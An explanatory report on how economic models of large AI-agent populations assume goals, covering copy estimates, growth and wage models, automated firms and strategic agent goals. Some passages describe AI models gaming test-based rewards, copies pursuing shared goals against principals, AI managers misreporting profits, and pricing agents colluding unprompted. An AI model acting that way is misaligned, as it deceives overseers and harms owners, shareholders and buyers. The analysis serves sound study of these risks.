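# What models of large AI populations assume about the agents' goals, and what follows for the economy and for risk

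## Goals, copies and economic models: the basic ideas

Models of large AI populations are used to work out what happens to an economy, and to the people in it, when millions of advanced AI systems do much of the work. Economists build them to study wages, growth and who ends up owning what. AI safety researchers build them to study whether people would stay in control. Some are systems of equations and some are scenarios in prose, but all of them need a motivational assumption, which is an assumption about what the AI systems want. Authors often leave it unstated. An economist who puts AI into a production function like any other machine, such as a lathe, has assumed that the AI wants nothing, and the forecast depends on that assumption as much as on any number in the model.

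This report uses "want" in the loose sense common in this literature, where a system wants something if its behaviour reliably pushes towards it. The word doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

### Agents and copies

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards an objective. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, gives the example of a system told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to choose products, deal with suppliers and set prices without anyone approving each step.

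The AI's own aims matter more as people leave more decisions to it. *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Korinek, 2026) describes four stages of this shift. At the first, a spreadsheet computes and a human decides. At the second, a credit-scoring system recommends and a human approves. At the third, a trading algorithm makes the decisions itself, within objectives set by a human. At the fourth, the AI interprets the objectives or sets them. We can ignore the question of aims for a spreadsheet, but aims are most of what we need to know about a system that sets its own objectives. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, says the world is moving rapidly from the second stage to the third, and that economics has barely begun to think about the third and fourth.

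A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds to whatever it receives. A company can load the same weights onto as many chips as it has, and each copy can then work on a different task, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done so far. Raising and schooling a human worker takes some twenty years. A new copy needs room on a chip and some electricity, so computing power sets the limit on how many can run at once:

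number of copies = available compute ÷ compute needed per copy

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in October 2025, works through a version of this division step by step. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia data-centre chip) for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day. After a cross-check against ChatGPT's message traffic, Epoch AI settled on about 19 trillion.

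The harder step is deciding how many tokens make up one worker's day. Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI some 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically spent between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the same output equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Blending the two approaches, Epoch AI arrived at 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that GPT-5 could do at all. An older method, which divides compute by an estimate of what a human brain performs, yields about 100,000. These estimates differ because they define one worker differently, not because the hardware changes, so a claim about "millions of AI workers" means little without that definition.

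More recent estimates are much larger. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, projects how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of the special memory those chips need, and multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run. It counts one continuously running session of a model as one agent, which matches the definition of a copy above. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives the result as about 30 to 170 million copies of leading models running at the same time. Each copy would run 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40, so together they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

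The number of agents that can run at once depends on both the model and the chip. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion of the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one Nvidia GB300 sustained 57.5 agents at a time in a benchmark of agent workloads, while the older H200 sustained only 1.4. These figures all describe capacity, but some chips will be used to train new models and others will wait for a data centre to house them. Li and Bye also leave open whether anyone will want to hire so many agents.

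### What a model has to specify

An economist who adds an actor to a model must specify what it wants, what it supplies to production, who receives its income, and how its population grows. Textbooks assume that people want consumption, supply labour, keep their wages, and multiply at a steady rate, and these assumptions are so familiar that they are easy to overlook. Textbooks make different assumptions about machines, and most work on AI has adopted them. As Hadfield and Koh observed in an earlier draft of their chapter, economists have largely studied AI as a tool that firms use in production.

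Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, set the two treatments side by side. Humans are agents: they absorb consumption spending, supply labour, and act on preferences. Machines are objects: they absorb investment spending, supply capital services, and do what the technology dictates. The numbers of both change over time by some rule. Put like that, the two columns look rather alike, and Korinek proposed to merge them. In his scheme humans and machines are both "entities". An entity absorbs resources in order to maintain itself, improve itself or proliferate. It supplies services. It behaves in a way that an observer can describe as if it had preferences. And its numbers grow from one period to the next according to

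N′ = G × N

where N is the number now, N′ the number in the next period, and G a growth function that depends on the resources each entity absorbs. People eat and machines draw electricity, and Korinek's view, as reported in the second part of Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, is that the two have the same economic function.

The entities meet in a single market-clearing equation, which requires that what the economy uses equals what it makes:

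Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

The raised letters are labels, h for humans and m for machines. X is the total a group absorbs, or the amount per member times the number of members. Y is total output. On the right, L is the services a group supplies, A is how productive those services are, and T is anything nobody can make more of, such as land. F is the function that relates these inputs to output.

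Some invented numbers show how the equation works. Suppose 100 people absorb 6 units each and 1,000 machines absorb 0.4 units each, using up an output of 1,000. Now add 500 machines with the same needs, so that machines absorb 600 units in total. If the new machines raise output by 300, people have 700 units to live on, up from 600. If land or energy is short and the new machines add only 150, people have 550. If this decline continues period after period, the result is what Korinek calls a Malthusian race between humans and machines.

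AI populations differ most visibly from human ones in how they grow. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing power rose 2.6-fold over the same period, so more and faster chips explain only part of the growth in capacity to run agents. The remaining factor, about 1.8, came from fitting more copies onto the same amount of compute. Nothing in human demography resembles this, and a modeller who carries over a constant growth rate from human populations will get the size of the AI workforce badly wrong within a year or two.

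The "as if" in Korinek's scheme deserves some suspicion, though. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, an earlier talk (Korinek, 2018), treats a machine's behaviour as maximising a utility function or, equivalently, its own growth. This is general enough to cover a large technology company, which Korinek offers as a forerunner of the intelligent machine because it spends heavily on maintaining and improving itself while its shareholders have little control. But a scheme this general can fail to distinguish different situations. In one outcome of the model in the same talk, machines absorb just enough to keep running, and humans receive everything else, including all the income from land and energy. Korinek says this could mean either that humans own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke", and every quantity in the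 economy is the same under both readings.

A description of who absorbs what is therefore not enough to tell us what goals the machines have or whether anybody owns them. The assumption about goals matters when circumstances change, and those are the cases with the highest stakes. If the owner stops paying for electricity, for example, a machine with no goals of its own halts, while one that seeks its own upkeep looks for another supply.

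### The principal-agent problem

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's. The standard example is a shop owner who hires a manager and leaves town. The manager knows how many customers came in and how hard the staff worked, but the owner sees only the takings and cannot tell whether a bad month was due to laziness or bad luck. Profit shares, inspections and the threat of dismissal reduce the loss, but no contract covers every situation the manager will meet.

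Hadfield and Koh apply this to AI. The developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and a reward, the score that training pushes the model to raise, takes the place of the contract. A reward is as incomplete as a contract, because nobody can list in advance every behaviour that should raise or lower the score. For example, if a developer wants working software and rewards a model for passing tests, the model can earn the reward by learning to pass the tests without fixing the software. Hadfield and Koh conclude that even if AI agents are optimisers, people cannot be sure what the agents optimise.

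This is worse than the shop owner's position in one respect. The owner does not know what the manager did, but has a fair idea of what the manager likes and can therefore offer a bonus, whereas an AI agent's interests are themselves uncertain. In another respect it may be better. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, but a developer can in theory design an AI agent's reward so that it never shirks, which would make monitoring unnecessary. These two points are in tension, because a developer who cannot fully specify a reward cannot count on having designed out shirking. Hadfield and Koh hedge the second point with the word "ostensibly".

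Copies of an AI model with the same weights are likely to share quirks, so their mistakes probably will not average out as human workers' mistakes mostly do. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Market prices still reflect people's real wants if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A million human buyers come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but a million copies probably do not.

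Even an agent that is loyal to its operator can harm other people. In his 2026 talk, Korinek separates direct alignment, where an AI achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it serves society's. A recommendation engine that holds users' attention but polarises them is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Better engineering may fix disloyalty to the operator, but harm to outsiders is a matter for institutions, as it is with human firms.

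### Self-regarding and impersonal goals

Korinek's scheme represents all machines with one letter, m, so it leaves open how they get on with each other. That depends on whether their goals are self-regarding or impersonal. A self-regarding goal is about the agent itself, for example "that I receive the pay". An impersonal goal is about the world, for example "that the factory is built".

Suppose two copies, A and B, have the same weights and are given 100 units to divide. If each wants its own pay, every unit that goes to A is a unit lost to B. They are rivals even though they are identical, because each copy's goal refers to itself. If both instead want the same factory built, each values the units only as a means to build it. If A can turn one unit into one brick and B can turn it into two, both will agree to give B all 100 units and get 200 bricks, without bargaining or a contract. If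 A wanted its own pay, it would give up its share only in exchange for something.

A principal who worries about disloyalty should care a good deal whether copies are self-regarding or share an impersonal goal. The principal can set self-regarding copies against each other, for instance by paying one to report another's mistakes. Copies that share an impersonal goal are harder to divide. This is very good for the principal if the goal is the principal's own, since the whole workforce then works toward it. If it is some other goal, a reward for informing has little effect, because the informer values money only as a means to the goal that both copies share. A copy that wants its own wage will also see another million copies as competition, whereas a copy whose goal is the factory will see them as help.

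Real cases may be less clear-cut. Copies with the same weights may receive different instructions, so two copies working for competing builders may want different factories. It is also unclear what "I" would refer to for software that runs in a million places. A copy that counted every instance of its model as itself would have a goal that is self-regarding in form, but in practice it would treat the other copies as allies.

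### Five assumptions about what the copies want

Most models of large AI populations rest on one of five motivational assumptions, or on a mixture of them.

| Assumption | What the copies want | Who gets the income | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs without goals | Nothing; their behaviour is part of the technology | Owners of the chips, the models and scarce resources such as land | Wages fall and wealth concentrates |
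| Profit maximisers | Profit for their owner | The owner | Harm to outsiders, such as price-fixing |
| Workers with careers | Their own pay, reputation and further use | The copies themselves, at least in part | Copies look good on whatever earns the reward and neglect the rest |
| Goals acquired in training | Whatever training happened to instil | The owner, for as long as people keep control | Copies pursue a shared goal against their principals |
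| Competition and replication | More copies of themselves, or behaviour that has this effect | The copies, which spend it on chips, energy and further copies | Machines crowd people out of scarce resources |

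## AI copies as inputs with no goals of their own

Most models of economic growth under advanced AI assume that AI copies have no goals of their own and follow instructions. Some models treat the copies as capital, like machines and buildings, and others treat them as extra labour. In both cases, a human owner receives the income.

Assuming that AI copies have no goals of their own is a sensible starting point because it lets economists keep equations they already know how to solve and fit to data. Adding a motive would mean guessing at the psychology of systems that do not exist yet. The assumption also describes present arrangements fairly well, since a company owns the weights, a customer writes the instructions, and the customer's money goes to the company. The fit is imperfect because there is evidence that some models' effort varies with a task's purpose, but growth models have always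 handled human workers whose effort varies too.

### One person and nine copies

A small example with invented numbers shows what the assumption settles and what it leaves open. Let output be

Y = K^(1/3) × (L + N)^(2/3)

where K is the stock of buildings and equipment, L the number of human workers and N the number of copies. Adding L and N together means that a copy is a perfect substitute for a person. The exponents give one third of output to the owners of K and two thirds to labour, which is close to the present split in rich countries.

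In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the amount that one more worker would add to output. Here that is

wage = (2/3) × (K ÷ (L + N))^(1/3)

Set K at 1 and keep it there, with one human worker, and let N rise from 0 to 9.

| | No copies | Nine copies | Share of output with nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 4.64 | 100% |
| Earned by the human worker | 0.67 | 0.31 | 7% |
| Earned by the copies | 0 | 2.79 | 60% |
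| Earned by the equipment | 0.33 | 1.55 | 33% |

Output rises to 4.6 times its old level. The human wage falls to 46% of its old level, because ten workers now share the equipment that one worker used to have. Human labour's share of output drops from 67% to 7%, and the copies' share is 60%.

The equations don't determine who spends that 60%. If the human worker owns the copies and the equipment, her income rises to 4.6 times its original level. If she owns neither, it falls by more than half. If the copies want things and keep their pay, while people still own the equipment, people would have 1.86 between them, which is more than the 1.00 they started with but well under half of the new output. Immigration works similarly, since newcomers keep their wages and the existing owners of capital gain from having more people to work with it. Trammell and Korinek draw the same comparison between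 immigrants and humanoid robots in their survey of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025).

The wage falls because K stays fixed. If equipment also grows tenfold, output reaches 10 and the wage returns to its old level, though the human share stays at 7%. So the lower wage may be temporary, unless a fixed resource such as land limits production.

### Who decides how much to save

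Over a longer period the number of copies depends on investment, because an economy can build more chips. Suppose K now includes those chips, and human labour has become such a small part of production that output depends on K alone:

Y = 0.3K

If 5% of the stock wears out each year, then

growth rate = (saving rate × 0.3) − 0.05

Saving 30% of output adds 9% to the stock each year. After wear, the economy grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years. If all output is reinvested, the economy grows by 25% a year and doubles in about three years. If saving falls below one sixth of output, the economy shrinks. The technology is the same in all these cases, so whoever chooses the saving rate determines how fast the economy grows.

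When copies have no goals, their human owners decide how much output to reinvest. People save to consume later, so they stop well short of reinvesting everything. Copies that wanted only more copies would have no such reason to hold back, and the economy could grow at 25% while people consumed none of its output.

Who receives the income matters even when all the savers are human. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economists Sachs and Kotlikoff in which the young earn wages and save half of them, while the old live off their investments and spend everything. Better robots lower wages, so the young save less and output ends up lower than before. In data on present-day savers, however, people who live on capital income tend to save more than people who live on wages. Trammell and Korinek also show that if machines keep getting more productive, the return on saving rises so much that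 growth accelerates anyway, unless people rapidly become less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

### What the growth models find

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes when one can take the other's place. Capital and labour are mostly complements today, so a factory that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone soon gains little from the next machine. Trammell and Korinek ask what happens if AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth without more workers. In the simplest version,

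Y = AK + BL

where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and B is the output of one person. As K grows, human labour's share, BL ÷ (AK + BL), falls towards zero. If A rises as well, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The labour share falls in nearly every model of automated production surveyed. An exception is a special case in which machines can build more machines without people, but human labour remains a fixed share of the cost of consumer goods. Automating only research would probably also leave workers with a positive share of income.

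The effect on wages is much less certain. If people and machines differ even slightly in what they do well, a huge stock of machines makes human work more valuable, and wages rise quickly while labour's share of income vanishes. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stagnate, and they can fall to zero if land is also scarce. Wages can also fall if better robots attract investment that would otherwise have gone into equipment for human workers.

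Scarce natural resources slow growth, but they now earn less than 5% of income. Trammell and Korinek calculate that even with a 5% resource share, full automation would raise the steady growth rate more than tenfold.

Yale economist Restrepo (2025) also finds that labour's share goes to zero. In his model, wages converge to the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work. If ten cents of compute can do an hour of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper cannot expect to earn much more than ten cents an hour. Some work that growth does not depend on may remain for people. Korinek has suggested childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI as areas where customers or society may still want a human.

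In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek report no sign of this transformation in the economic data. Capital and labour were still complements, and the growth rate was not rising. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it looks, because in models where AI automates research first, growth takes off with very little warning.

The survey gives little space to the copies' goals. Its earlier version mentions Korinek's 2018 model, in which human wages can fall to zero unless the machines need human labour to maintain them. In the other models of production, machines do not spend money themselves.

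### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, is more explicit about the assumption and quantifies its implications. It compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI agents can replace both and can multiply as computing gets cheaper.

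Production in Agent World has the same form as in the worked example, with an exponent of 0.35 on capital and an added term for technology. Each agent does the work of one to ten people. Agents also do research, which improves the technology and makes every worker more productive. Society saves 20% to 30% of output, and 5% of ordinary capital wears out each year. Because many of the AI-related numbers are little better than guesses, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values drawn from wide ranges.

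| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |

By 2045, Agent World's output is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. The gap is smaller in a typical run, at about 1.7 times after twenty years of median growth rates, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raises the average. In about 2% of runs Tool World produces more, usually because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

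The differences between runs come mostly from how many agents a unit of computing hardware can support and what share of output is spent on that hardware. In the model, people set that share when they decide how much to save.

Sytsma states that Agent World assumes agents "work reliably for human ends". The model leaves out how income is distributed, and Sytsma acknowledges that the returns might go to the AI systems themselves. The figure of 3.6 therefore compares the two economies' output, and people in Agent World could receive much less than their economy produces.

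The report also estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for its lower output through 2045, depending on society's attitude to risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the danger is human extinction or a permanent loss of control. But in the median run, if agents can start to replicate one year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. That gives developers a strong reason to hurry, which could undermine the safety work that Agent World assumes.

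### The risks that remain if copies obey

If the assumption is right and every copy does as its owner says, 93% of output in the worked example goes to whoever owns the copies and the equipment. Almost everyone could be rich if ownership is broad, but if a few companies own the copies, most people depend on a wage that has fallen by half or on what the government gives them.

Redistribution might be easier in such an economy. One standard argument against high taxes is that they discourage productive people from working, but goalless copies work just as hard however heavily the state taxes their owners. The harder problem may be political. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on AI that can replace human labour, argues that such AI gives society less incentive to care about people and further entrenches existing powers. In the example, a general strike would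 cut output to zero before the copies arrive, but by only about 7% with nine copies at work. Workers therefore lose most of their bargaining power along with their share of income.

Obedience also gives power to whoever issues the orders. A ruler today needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, since a dictator who had them would no longer need people's cooperation. It also warns that insiders could plant hidden instructions in military AI, and that a country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance.

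*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the general argument that an AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity, if it fully shared its controllers' goals, would give them more power than any existing technology could. Plausibly, nobody can be trusted with that much power. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk of misalignment but can increase the risk of misuse.

This does not show that disaster would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one must explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. That is a fair demand, but obedient copies provide part of the explanation. Refusal by soldiers and civil servants is one of the usual means of correction, and replacing them with copies that never refuse removes it. The paper adds that spreading powerful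 AI widely has its own dangers, because more actors are harder to monitor.

At least one developer has chosen not to aim for pure obedience. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that Claude is meant to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If the training works, this protects against an owner's abuse of power, but the copies can no longer be assumed to have no goals, and outsiders have to trust the values that the company put in.

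### Spending, preferences and property

Critics of these growth models mostly accept the mathematics. They object that the models carry over assumptions, often unstated, from an economy run by people, and that advanced AI could make several of these assumptions false.

Models that treat AI copies as inputs assume that only people consume. In standard economics a firm's profit matters because a human owner eventually spends it. If AI systems own capital and have goals, their purchases are consumption too, and an economy can grow quickly while making things that no person wants.

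Another assumption is that people's preferences are fairly stable and their own. Economists usually judge an outcome by how well it gives people what they want. But an AI system far more capable than its users might be able to change what they want, much as parents shape the tastes and beliefs of a five-year-old. If it did, customers' satisfaction would no longer be good evidence that they were better off.

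The models also assume that property rights will hold. Owning shares or a house largely means that a bank or a government has recorded the ownership in a database and that somebody will enforce it, so an owner's claim to the copies' income is only as secure as the institutions that record and enforce it.

A related criticism concerns comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive worker still has something to trade because the more productive one cannot do everything at once. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him because typing would take time from her legal work. But if the lawyer is an AI system, its owner can start another copy to do the typing. The secretary must then compete with that copy on cost, as in Restrepo's model. Comparative advantage still holds, but the wage it supports may be too low to live on.

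Some critics conclude that we can learn almost nothing from models built on so many doubtful assumptions. If a forecast depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold only 0.6% of the time. But the assumptions are probably not independent, and some could probably be wrong without ruining the forecast.

More sympathetic readers reply that the main forecasts, fast growth and a shrinking share for human labour, do not depend on these assumptions. They seem right about those two forecasts. In the worked example, human labour earns 7% of output whether the other 93% goes to shareholders or to the copies. AI systems that buy things add to demand, and if they reinvest more than people would, growth speeds up.

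The criticism is more serious for conclusions about how well people will live. Output is 4.64 in every case, but people's total income is 4.64 if they own the copies and the equipment, 1.86 if they own only the equipment, and 0.31 if they lose both and have only their wages.

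## AI copies as profit maximisers for their owners

Growth models in which copies have no goals still contain a profit motive, because economists assume that the firm using the copies maximises profit. While people run the firm, modellers don't need to specify whether the copies share that aim. If copies replace the managers too, they choose the prices, products and investments, so modellers have to give them a goal, usually profit for the firm's owner. The income still goes to owners, so the earlier results on growth and labour's share carry over. The new questions are how large such firms would grow and how they would treat rivals, customers and neighbours.

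### A firm run by copies

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, is "25% sure" that the essay is roughly right about how such firms will work.

Patel uses Google as an example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees, so he relies on reports from about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI with Pichai's judgement could fill all 30,000 posts. They could review every change to the code and handle every negotiation, and a central copy could learn from what all the others saw. Good engineers would be cheap to copy, so the scarce resource would be very expensive thinking about the largest decisions. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running the central AI alone.

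In Patel's account, the principal-agent problem disappears inside this firm because every employee works only for the company's profit. This combines two claims, that the copies agree with each other and that they agree on profit. Copying helps only with agreement, since 30,000 copies of a manager who secretly cares about market share will all care about market share.

Copies can still disagree if they have different instructions. Those running the maps and search divisions may fight over the same budget, as human division heads do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also raises the possibility that a fully automated corporation could become a "group agent" with motives distinct from those of its members. An owner would then have to check what the firm as a whole pursues, not just what each copy pursues.

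### Coase and the size of firms

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when a business could buy every service it needs on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, because someone has to find a supplier, agree a price and enforce the deal. A manager who can tell an employee what to do avoids these costs, but managing people has its own costs, which rise as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more activity inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

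Suppose each outside deal costs 10 to arrange, and managing the first activity in-house costs 1, the second 2, and so on. The firm will run ten activities itself. If AI halves the cost of managing, it will run twenty. Patel expects firms to become much larger for this reason, since few forms of management could be cheaper than messaging an exact copy of yourself.

But AI may also make markets cheaper to use, because agents can search for suppliers and draft contracts. If the cost of an outside deal halves as well, the firm in the example goes back to ten activities. Coase's argument therefore predicts larger firms only if AI cuts the cost of managing more than the cost of trading.

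Hadfield and Koh add two reasons to expect firms to grow. AI agents produce data as they work, and a firm can use that data to improve all its other agents, so costs may keep falling as the firm expands. Agents that are good at one task may also be good at related ones, which would let a firm spread into new industries. Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm doesn't necessarily have the power to raise prices.

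Patel does not think one firm will inevitably absorb the whole economy. A company's plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide. A division that sells only to other divisions never finds out whether outside customers would pay for its product. As a company grows, more of its activity goes untested in this way, and its plans can drift further from what customers want.

### Coordination thresholds

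In October 2026 the DeepMind Institute, part of Google DeepMind, published an essay on when very capable AI would change the economy. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, put the emphasis on coordination thresholds as well as skill. The accompanying paper contains the mathematics. There, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, which is how well an agent does its own tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their main example,

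output per worker = L × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where m is the number of workers, L their competence and c their average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last term is the net cost of working together. If c is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the gain, and output per worker peaks at

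best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

| Coordination score | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | about 7 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for the best group size includes the copies' coordination score but not their competence. Copies that became a hundred times better at coding would therefore still work best in groups of seven if their coordination score stayed at 0.78. But a small improvement in coordination near the threshold could remove the limit on group size.

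The copies' goals affect c. Imas and colleagues argue that human firms stop growing partly because people look after their own careers, while copies of one model "execute a common objective". The shared aim that Patel assumes is therefore one reason c might be high for AI. If copies had competing aims, c would be lower and their firms smaller.

So far c appears to be well below the threshold of 1. Imas and colleagues cite measurements by Ord in which a team of AI agents' output grows with team size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by 39% to 60%. These figures probably understate the value of teams because they leave out the time teams save.

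Another weakness of copies, which Patel's account plays down, is that they all have the same strengths and gaps. In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A product needs both skills, so each person alone has a competence of only 1.8, while the two together reach 5. An AI that scored 4 on both tasks would beat either person working alone but lose to the pair, and adding identical copies would not help. Patel does expect firms to train specialised copies, and to copy whole teams with complementary skills, which would narrow this human advantage.

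When the AI matches the average person working alone, all fourteen people in the example keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall by 30% and the coordinators' by 46%. Once c passes 1, a single giant AI firm supplies the large market, while human firms can survive in a small one. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

The giant firm in this model makes no profit because anyone can rent the same copies at the same price. If it charged more than its costs, it would lose the market to a newcomer. Patel expects a firm's value to lie in data and models that competitors cannot obtain. If so, a newcomer could not match the giant's costs, and the gains from its size would go to its owners instead of its customers. An AI firm's profit therefore depends a good deal on who else can run the same AI.

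Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a "firm singularity" in practice.

### Managers and shareholders

Patel makes one large exception to the claim that automated firms solve the principal-agent problem. He expects the problem to get worse between the AI managers and the shareholders. The managers would know everything that happens in the company, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now.

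When all the copies share the boss's goal, the firm is more efficient, but its shareholders lose some protection. In a human company, an ambitious deputy may expose a chief executive's mistakes, or a disgruntled accountant may go to the press, but these copies have no reason to do either.

Profit and loss still provide an outside check, but shareholders see the profit that managers report. If the AI copies managing a firm want reported profit to be high, they appear to want the same thing as the owners as long as honest work is the easiest way to raise it. When postponing a cost or overvaluing an asset becomes easier, their interests diverge, and the shareholders losing money are the last to find out. Independent auditors would help, provided they were not copies of the same model.

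### When an owner does better with a different goal

An owner who could overcome all this and build an agent that maximised the firm's profit might still prefer a different agent, because rivals respond to what they expect the firm's agent to do.

Take two firms that sell the same product and have no costs. The price is

P = 100 − Q

where Q is their combined output. Each firm has an AI agent that chooses how much to produce. If the rival produces r, a profit-maximising agent picks the output q that makes (100 − q − r) × q as large as possible, which is q = (100 − r) ÷ 2. Both agents are doing this at once only when each produces 33.3 units. The price is then 33.3, and each owner earns 1,111.

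Now suppose one owner can make her agent value sales as well as profit, by crediting it with 20 for each unit sold. The bonus is for units rather than revenue because, with no costs, revenue is the same as profit. Her agent produces more, and the rival's agent, expecting this, produces less. Her profit rises to 1,244, and the other owner's falls to 711. He can recover some of the loss by giving his own agent the same bonus, which brings each owner's profit to 800. Neither owner can then gain by changing only their own agent's bonus, although both were better off when neither agent had one.

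| What the agents do | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each owner | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| Each also values sales | 40 | 20 | 800 | 3,200 |
| They collude | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

The last column shows the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they pay. When owners compete through the goals they give their agents, buyers gain more than the owners lose.

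The reasoning comes from *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), which examines the incentives that competing owners give their managers. Hadfield and Koh extend the idea to AI agents in a "preference selection game", where people first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain with each other. An owner who hires a human manager has to work with the manager's existing tastes, but a developer can in principle choose an AI agent's goals quite freely, so the strategic choice of agents' goals may become more common.

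The bonus works only if the rival can see it and believes that it will stay. If an owner announced the bonus and then secretly removed it, rivals would soon find out. AI agents may have an advantage over human managers here, because other agents might be able to inspect their code.

Buyers do not always benefit from the goals that owners choose for their agents. Suppose the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, with each selling 100 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. Profit-maximising agents would charge 33.3, and each owner would earn 2,222. An owner does better with an agent that gives less weight to sales than a profit maximiser would, because the rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. When both owners do this, the price rises to 36.4 and each earns 2,314, at the buyers' expense. So the goals that owners would choose for their agents,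 and who benefits, depend on how the firms compete.

When owners tell their agents to bargain hard, everyone can end up worse off. Suppose two agents have 100 to divide, and each owner tells her agent to walk away unless it gets at least 60. Either instruction would work well against an ordinary opponent, but together they leave both owners with nothing. This is the "race to the bottom" that Hadfield and Koh warn about.

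### Collusion

Profit-maximising agents can also reach the bottom row of the table without any change to their goals. If each produces 25 units, the price is 50 and each owner earns 1,250. In a single round, either agent could cheat by producing 37.5 units while the other held back, and earn 1,406. But firms usually compete repeatedly. If the rival responds by returning to ordinary competition, the cheat gains 156 once and then earns 139 less in every later round. In a market where prices change daily, an agent that cares about future profit will see that cheating loses money overall.

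Agents can collude without being told to, and pricing algorithms have learned to do so in experiments. In *The economics of agents*, the economist Cowen (2026) expects suppliers to try to collude through their agents, and thinks collusion may also happen without the suppliers intending it. The law might have no simple remedy, because outsiders would find it hard to tell what the agents were doing. Cowen adds that collusion tends to be unstable, so he expects some prices to climb for a while and then drop suddenly when an agent stops colluding or a new competitor arrives.

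The company that sells the agents may also benefit from high prices. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer could supply competing firms with agents that happen to be good at keeping prices high. Both owners in the example would pay more for an agent that earned them 1,250 than for one that earned them 1,111, and they would not need to speak to each other.

In all these cases the agents are, in Korinek's terms, directly aligned but not socially aligned, so making them more loyal to their owners would not reduce the harm to buyers.

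### Profit as an incomplete instruction

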